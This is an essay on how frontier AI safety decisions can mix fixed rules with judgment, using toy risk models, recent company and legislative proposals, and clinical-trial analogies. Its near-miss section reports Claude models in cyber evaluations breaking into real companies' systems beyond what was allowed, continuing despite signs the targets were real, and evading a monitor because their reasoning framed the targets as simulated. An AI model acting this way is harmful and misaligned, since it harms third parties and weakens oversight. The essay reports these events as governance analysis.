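A mistaken rule can itself cause a catastrophe. A developer might adopt the rule "release if the model passes" when it believes a dangerous model would cause a harm of 100, and still follow it when models can cause a harm of 1,000. Each model released after passing has a 1.4 percent chance of causing the larger harm. Over twelve releases, the chance that at least one model is dangerous is about 15 percent. If several companies follow the same rule, they all make the same mistake, whereas separate decision-makers might not all make it.

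A rule that is too strict can also do great damage if it keeps a useful model from people who need it in an emergency. But the developer still has the model and can release it once somebody notices the mistake. The case for caution is weakest when the emergency would be over before that happened.

### Learning when disasters are rare

People can correct a bad speed limit because accidents are common enough to count. Catastrophes are rare, so even a reckless policy usually appears to work. In the release example, 98.6 percent of the models that pass the sound test are safe, so a developer that releases them will nearly always seem to have been right.

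At a harm of 1,000, it matters a great deal whether 1.4 percent or 0.5 percent of released models are dangerous. Three leading developers released at least 39 models in 22 months. The chance of 39 releases without a disaster would be 58 percent if 1.4 percent of releases were dangerous and 82 percent if 0.5 percent were, so a clean record that long hardly distinguishes the two rates. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.5 percent, the developers would need about 600 releases without a disaster, which would take around 28 years at the same pace.

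Judgment has this problem too. When a decision-maker ignores warnings and no disaster follows, the warnings look exaggerated. A decision-maker who holds a model back may never find out whether it was dangerous, and so may never learn that the decision was too strict. Precedents built on such decisions may make people more confident without making their decisions better. A disaster would provide clearer evidence, but rules and judgment are both meant to prevent one.

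### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner if they notice them and interpret them correctly. NASA noticed O-ring damage before Challenger's last launch but, according to Vaughan, came to treat it as normal.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three near misses with AI models. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a fictional computer system and find a hidden piece of information. It also told the model that it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left a connection open. The models broke into real systems:

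- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

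The earliest of these runs dated from April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed the attacks until the company began looking, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The two victims it could reach by July 30 had not detected the attacks either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

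The Mythos 5 incident that AISI reported on August 4 was different because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the first three incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, but that model kept attacking in most replays.

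The first interpretation was the more favorable one to Anthropic, though it was also made quickly and based largely on what the models had written about their own reasoning. Anthropic corrected it within six weeks and gave METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access for its own investigation. If Anthropic had kept the records to itself, outsiders could not have known that the first interpretation was too favorable.

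In its audits before release, Anthropic had seen no warning of behavior as serious as that in the incidents, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real. It has now added one. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was fake.

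The investigation also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When the monitor ran without that reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic also now says it was a mistake to leave one set of exercises out of Mythos 5's training. The exercises taught the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate barrier, and Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it with fresh test results for both versions in hand. A rule requiring the version with the better alignment score would have avoided the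 mistake, but it would often have made Anthropic choose based on noise.

The incidents, which Anthropic calls "valuable warning shots", are a limited guide to catastrophe. The models attacked alone, kept to their assigned tasks and did not hide what they did. They also ran without the safeguards used on released models, and Anthropic found that its newest cyber filters would have blocked all three of the attacks it reported in July. The incidents are evidence of some of the steps that could lead to a disaster, but not of how often all of those steps would occur together.

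A near miss is also stronger evidence of danger than its absence is of safety. Suppose that half of dangerous models have a near miss during testing, and 5 percent of safe ones do. If a model passes the sound test but has a near miss, its chance of being dangerous rises from 1.4 to about 12 percent, and the developer should withhold it even if the harm is only 100. If it passes without a near miss, the chance falls to 0.7 percent, which is still too high for release when the harm is 1,000. If the developer notices only half of near misses, seeing none lowers the chance only to 1.1 percent.

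## Combining fixed rules with judgment

A framework can fix some parts of a frontier decision in advance and leave others open. It might set a pass mark and let someone be stricter, set a waiting period and leave open what happens afterwards, or keep a broad standard and have someone other than the developer apply it. How well this works depends on which parts the framework fixes and who judges the rest.

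### Discretion to tighten only

A rule can set a minimum level of caution that a decision-maker may exceed but not lower. In the release example, the decision-maker can withhold a model that passed its test but cannot release one that failed. Suppose again that a dangerous model does 100 in harm, that one model in five recognizes the test, and that the decision-maker always notices when one does. The table gives the average value to society per model tested.

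| Share of harm the decision-maker feels | Fixed rule | Tighten only | Free discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (unbiased) | 1.89 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 50 percent | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 20 percent | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| 5 percent | 1.89 | 1.89 | −5 |
| Four times the harm (overcautious) | 1.89 | 0 | 0 |

An unbiased decision-maker holds back the models that passed a weakened test, which raises the value from 1.89 to 2.12. A decision-maker who feels 5 percent of the harm would release everything if free to, but under this arrangement does no worse than the rule. The arrangement works like the ceiling in the delegation model.

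If the decision-maker can only tighten the rule, the company also doesn't need to know how biased that person is toward release. A 10 percent chance of appointing someone unbiased adds 0.023 per model, and a biased appointee who follows the rule takes nothing away. Under free discretion, a 3 percent chance of appointing someone who always releases was enough to cancel the expected gain.

The drawback is that nobody can override a false alarm, even if later evidence proves the model is safe. Under a sound test, this gives up as much as 0.90 per model tested. An overcautious decision-maker can also hold back every model, as in the last row.

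A more serious weakness is that the power to tighten the rule has no effect if the person who holds it never wants to use it. In this example, that includes anyone who feels less than 77 percent of the harm. If the pass mark is too lenient, a biased developer will leave it that way.

Developers are sometimes stricter than their rules require, as OpenAI was when it slowed its work before it had firmly determined that Astra was Critical. But a company that relies on its own leaders to do this will get the most protection when those leaders are already cautious and least need rules. It could instead give the power to impose stricter limits to someone with less to gain from the release.

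### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a decision-maker break a rule in exceptional cases, subject to a penalty. The political economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed escape clauses in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than the government does, but it can still override the banker if it accepts a penalty.

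If the government could override the banker without penalty, it would do so whenever convenient, and the public would not trust the appointment. If overriding were impossible, the banker might keep inflation low through a severe shock when almost everyone would be better off with a temporary exception. Lohmann found that the best penalty lies between these extremes. The banker then acts independently in ordinary times, and in a crisis gives way just enough to avoid an override.

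In the release example, suppose a developer that feels 10 percent of the harm may release a failed model if it pays a fee. Without new evidence, releasing the model would gain the developer 1.67 before the fee if the test was sound and 2.83 if it was weakened. If new evidence proved the model safe, the gain would be the full 5. With a fee of 3, the developer would therefore release a failed model only if new evidence proved it safe. A developer that feels none of the harm would gain 5 in every case, so any fee high enough to deter bad overrides would also deter good ones.

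Someone also has to set and collect the fee for overriding the rule. Even then, a lack of overrides doesn't prove that the rule is holding. In Lohmann's model, the government never has to override the central banker because the banker gives way first. Similarly, a safety team that expects its leadership to overrule it might soften its advice, and outsiders would see no override.

A presumptive rule sets a default and specifies what evidence can overturn it. For example, a framework could require the developer to hold a model that fails a test unless it passes two further tests by separate outside teams. After one fail on a sound test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 33 percent. One independent pass would lower it to 5.9 percent, still slightly above the 5 percent limit for release, and a second would lower it to 0.8 percent. This exception would recover 0.49 of the 0.90 lost to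 false alarms under a sound test.

The calculation holds only if the tests' errors are independent. A model that recognizes one test may recognize the next two, and three passes would then be little stronger evidence than one. The teams would need to use different methods, which makes the exception harder to write in advance.

OpenAI's escape clause for responding to less careful rivals combines a rule with a standard. The rule requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment publicly. Before adjusting, OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm," as quoted by AI News, that the risk landscape has changed, a standard it applies to itself. The public announcement is therefore the main constraint that OpenAI can't loosen through its own judgment.

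### Waiting periods

A rule can also fix when something may happen and leave open whether it should. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argued that such rules can reduce conflicts of interest and give people time to get past emotional or hasty reasoning. The US Constitution, for instance, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Members can still vote for any salary, but they can't be sure they will be in office to receive it.

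In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. No one could use a much more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of its successors until the period ended. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

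The length of the waiting period, in days, is a fixed rule. Whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities" and whether work enhances future models are standards that require judgment. The agency also has discretion to tighten the requirement by lengthening the wait.

A fixed wait has an advantage over a pass mark when models can recognize tests, because a model cannot shorten the wait by behaving well. It also avoids some difficult decisions about whether a threshold has been crossed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, though the two may measure progress differently. With a fixed wait, it matters less whether the true figure is slightly above or below two.

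Waiting for more information does not by itself improve the decision that follows. Suppose nobody can tell at first whether a model recognized its test, but 60 days of research always reveals this. The delay lowers the value of each model eventually released by 0.1. An unbiased decision-maker will hold back the models that passed a weakened test, and the average value rises from 1.89 to 2.06. A decision-maker who feels only half of the harm learns the same thing but still has too little reason to hold those models back, so they are released and the average value falls to 1.82.

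Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that it can still use the model for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend that delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The postponement combines a fixed rule, the minimum wait, with a judgment about whether progress is sufficient to end it.

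Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that waiting 14 days per generation of models is far too short. If six more generations would be enough for AI to escape human control, the waits would add only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, before any extension by the agency. Häggström also objects to Amodei making the longer waits conditional on competitors doing the same, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally.

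Amodei replies that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. A short delay at least lets the company find out whether it can separate capability research from other work. The rule is easiest to evade at that boundary, since a tool built for safety research may also help to train a stronger model. A developer could also release improvements in small steps, so that no single model was significantly more capable than the last.

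### Evaluators inside the company

A company can leave a standard open to judgment but let outsiders examine how it applies that standard. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, with access similar to that of its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. The model may already have done damage during internal use, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception, thinks such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

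On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with the research organizations Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI set protocols for the work, including its scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Most of this is procedure that the parties can settle beforehand, but the evaluators use judgment to decide which findings are worrying.

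The terms vary between pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

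Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

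Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, a company could choose a narrow question and present a reassuring answer as a general endorsement. If evaluators can report what they were not allowed to examine, readers can judge how much the answer covers.

Publication works through the developer's own incentives, so it has the same limits as other reputational penalties. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model passed only a weakened test. A developer that feels half of the harm still gains 1.75 by releasing the model, and would hold it back if the report caused a loss of trust worth more than that. For a developer that feels 5 percent of the harm, the loss would have to exceed 4.68, nearly the whole value of the release. Evaluators without the power to stop a release are therefore most useful with companies that are only moderately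 biased.

### A government with power to block

Anthropic long favored laws that required disclosure but let companies choose their own safety measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation might have imposed pointless duties while missing the most important dangers. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for rules similar to those for aviation, under which models would undergo technical tests and the government could block any that fell short of high standards.

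A related proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses a fixed rule to determine which models and companies the law would cover. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers have more than 500 million dollars in AI revenue or spend more than 1 billion dollars on AI research. The government could then apply a standard, blocking or deterring the deployment of covered models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

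Such a power is also discretion to tighten, because the government can stop a release but can't order one. In the release example, if an official blocked every model, society would lose 1.89 per model compared with the fixed rule. That is much less than the 6.89 it could lose by giving free discretion to someone who always releases.

The example leaves out the risk of political abuse. In mid-2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for all users, and the administration gave no public explanation, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. If officials don't have to give reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they are responding to danger or punishing a company. Amodei wants the blocking power to cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI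 research, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

### A court as the judge

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would let a court decide whether to block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

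These numbers, categories and deadlines are rules, but the test of whether a risk is foreseeable and imminent is a standard that a federal judge would apply. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

A court is a natural protection against a biased developer and a vindictive government, because a judge has no revenue at stake and has to hear both sides. But a neutral judge can still reach bad decisions if the law sets the wrong standard of proof. In most civil cases in the United States, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a court required the same proof that a model was dangerous. In the release example, a model that failed a sound test has a 33 percent chance of being dangerous, so the court would allow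 its release, even though release is worthwhile only if that chance is no more than 5 percent.

Under that burden of proof, a developer that wanted to release everything could do so, and society would lose 5 per model. Society would do much better if the developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 5 percent. Who has to prove what, and how convincingly, can therefore matter as much as who the judge is.

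The bill would also require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was imminent, but explicitly requiring the court to consider only the harm of blocking the model could still make the judge more likely to allow its release.

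Critics also object that evaluators could certify themselves and that developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Another objection is that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, while the bill would override several state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He calls Anthropic's draft remarkably rigid but thinks its provisions on company security and automated AI research are better.

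Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November essay went further than the draft on several of the disputed points. It called for testing by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block internal training as well as releases. It also proposed blocking training or deployment at set capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match. Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum that states can generally exceed, and he opposed any weakening of existing liability.

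Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Amodei's thresholds could become rules if a law or regulator specified both them and the matching safety measures. Until then, whoever decides whether safety has kept pace with capabilities applies a standard.

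### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 fixes what large frontier developers have to disclose but lets them decide most of what their safety practices contain. It requires them to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and gives government bodies power to check what they claim.

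The report presents this as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting too long may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use, so it sets procedural rules first and leaves companies to interpret safety standards, much as GovAI's principles-first proposal would.

SB 53 also makes a framework somewhat harder to rewrite. A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This works as an escape clause, because a company can still loosen its framework to suit a finished model as long as it does so publicly.

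The legal duty to follow a published framework may have the unwelcome effect of encouraging developers to write standards where they might otherwise have written rules, unless officials insist on more detail. A company can much more easily argue that it kept a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" than a promise not to release a model that fails a test. The Carnegie report says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

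Before SB 53 passed, LawAI also warned that a fixed threshold for coverage can become too broad, too narrow or both at once as technology changes, and that California's AI legislation tends to leave out ways of updating it. SB 53 partly addresses this with an annual review, but the recommendations change the law only if the legislature acts on them. Anthropic, which supported the law, now thinks progress has been so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

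### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold.

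Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. But it does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

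By Kaplow's definitions, the proposal is so far almost entirely a standard. Perplexity provides a number but not a pass mark, and people would still have to judge whether safeguards were sufficient. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, though a statement of principles could be a first step toward an agreement that includes numbers.

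The argument for sharing the thresholds is stronger. OpenAI fears that cautious companies will fall behind without shared thresholds, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A common limit would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI had asked in an earlier statement for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Perplexity might be more useful for triggering another requirement than for measuring danger. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. Companies could turn that part of the proposal into a fixed rule if they agreed on how much perplexity must improve to count as significant. They would all have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. A model could become more dangerous in one field without predicting text much better overall, so someone would still need the power to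 impose a wait when the rule did not require one.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has long combined fixed limits with independent judgment. In a large trial, researchers may look at the results several times before the planned end, in case the treatment proves harmful or so effective that it would be wrong to withhold it. Repeated looks make false positives more likely. If a drug has no effect and researchers test the accumulating results five times, with a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one is about 14 percent. A similar problem arises when a developer is allowed to repeat a safety test until its model passes.

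Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial begins. In a common design by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, early results have to be extremely strong to stop a trial. With five looks at the data, the required p-value is about 0.000005 at the first look and 0.04 at the last. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent.

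An independent monitoring committee then compares the results with the boundary. It normally knows which patients received the drug, while the company and the doctors running the trial do not. The committee treats the boundary as a guide and also considers side effects, the quality of the data and results from other trials. It usually makes a recommendation, and the trial's sponsor decides.

The committee can prevent serious harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and many expected this to save lives. The trial's committee recommended stopping two of the drugs early, in 1989. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

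A monitoring committee can also continue a trial despite favorable early results. During the CHARM program, which tested the drug candesartan in about 7,600 people with heart failure, an early difference in deaths crossed the boundary for stopping, but the committee let the program continue. By the end, 23 percent of patients on candesartan and 25 percent on placebo had died, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Stopping early would have made the drug's effect on survival look much larger than it later did. But if the early result had been right, continuing would have left patients on placebo without a drug that reduced deaths.

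Frontier developers could copy medicine's practice of separating the people who want a result from the people who see it first. An outside committee could receive test results before the product team, judge them against a pass mark fixed in advance, and demand more evidence even after a pass. Its members would need protection from the developer, which may choose and pay them, as sponsors often do in medicine.

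Other features of trial committees are harder to copy in frontier AI. Trial committees compare randomly chosen groups on an outcome that researchers named in advance, and they can draw on thousands of earlier trials. They also wait for deaths and injuries to accumulate. A frontier AI committee could not wait for catastrophes to accumulate, so it would have to count near misses.

Suppose a developer gives each model that passes a sound test to a small group of users before a general release, with a rule to withdraw any model that has a near miss at this stage. Suppose also that half of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones have a near miss. For every 1,000 models tested, the developer would withdraw 5 of the 10 dangerous models that passed and 36 of the 720 safe ones. If the small release itself did no harm, the average value would rise from 2.65 to about 2.95.

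The developer can set its response to a near miss in advance, but someone still has to decide whether an event was one. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its interpretation of its models' attacks on real companies. A committee that saw the records directly could decide for itself without waiting for the developer to revise its interpretation.
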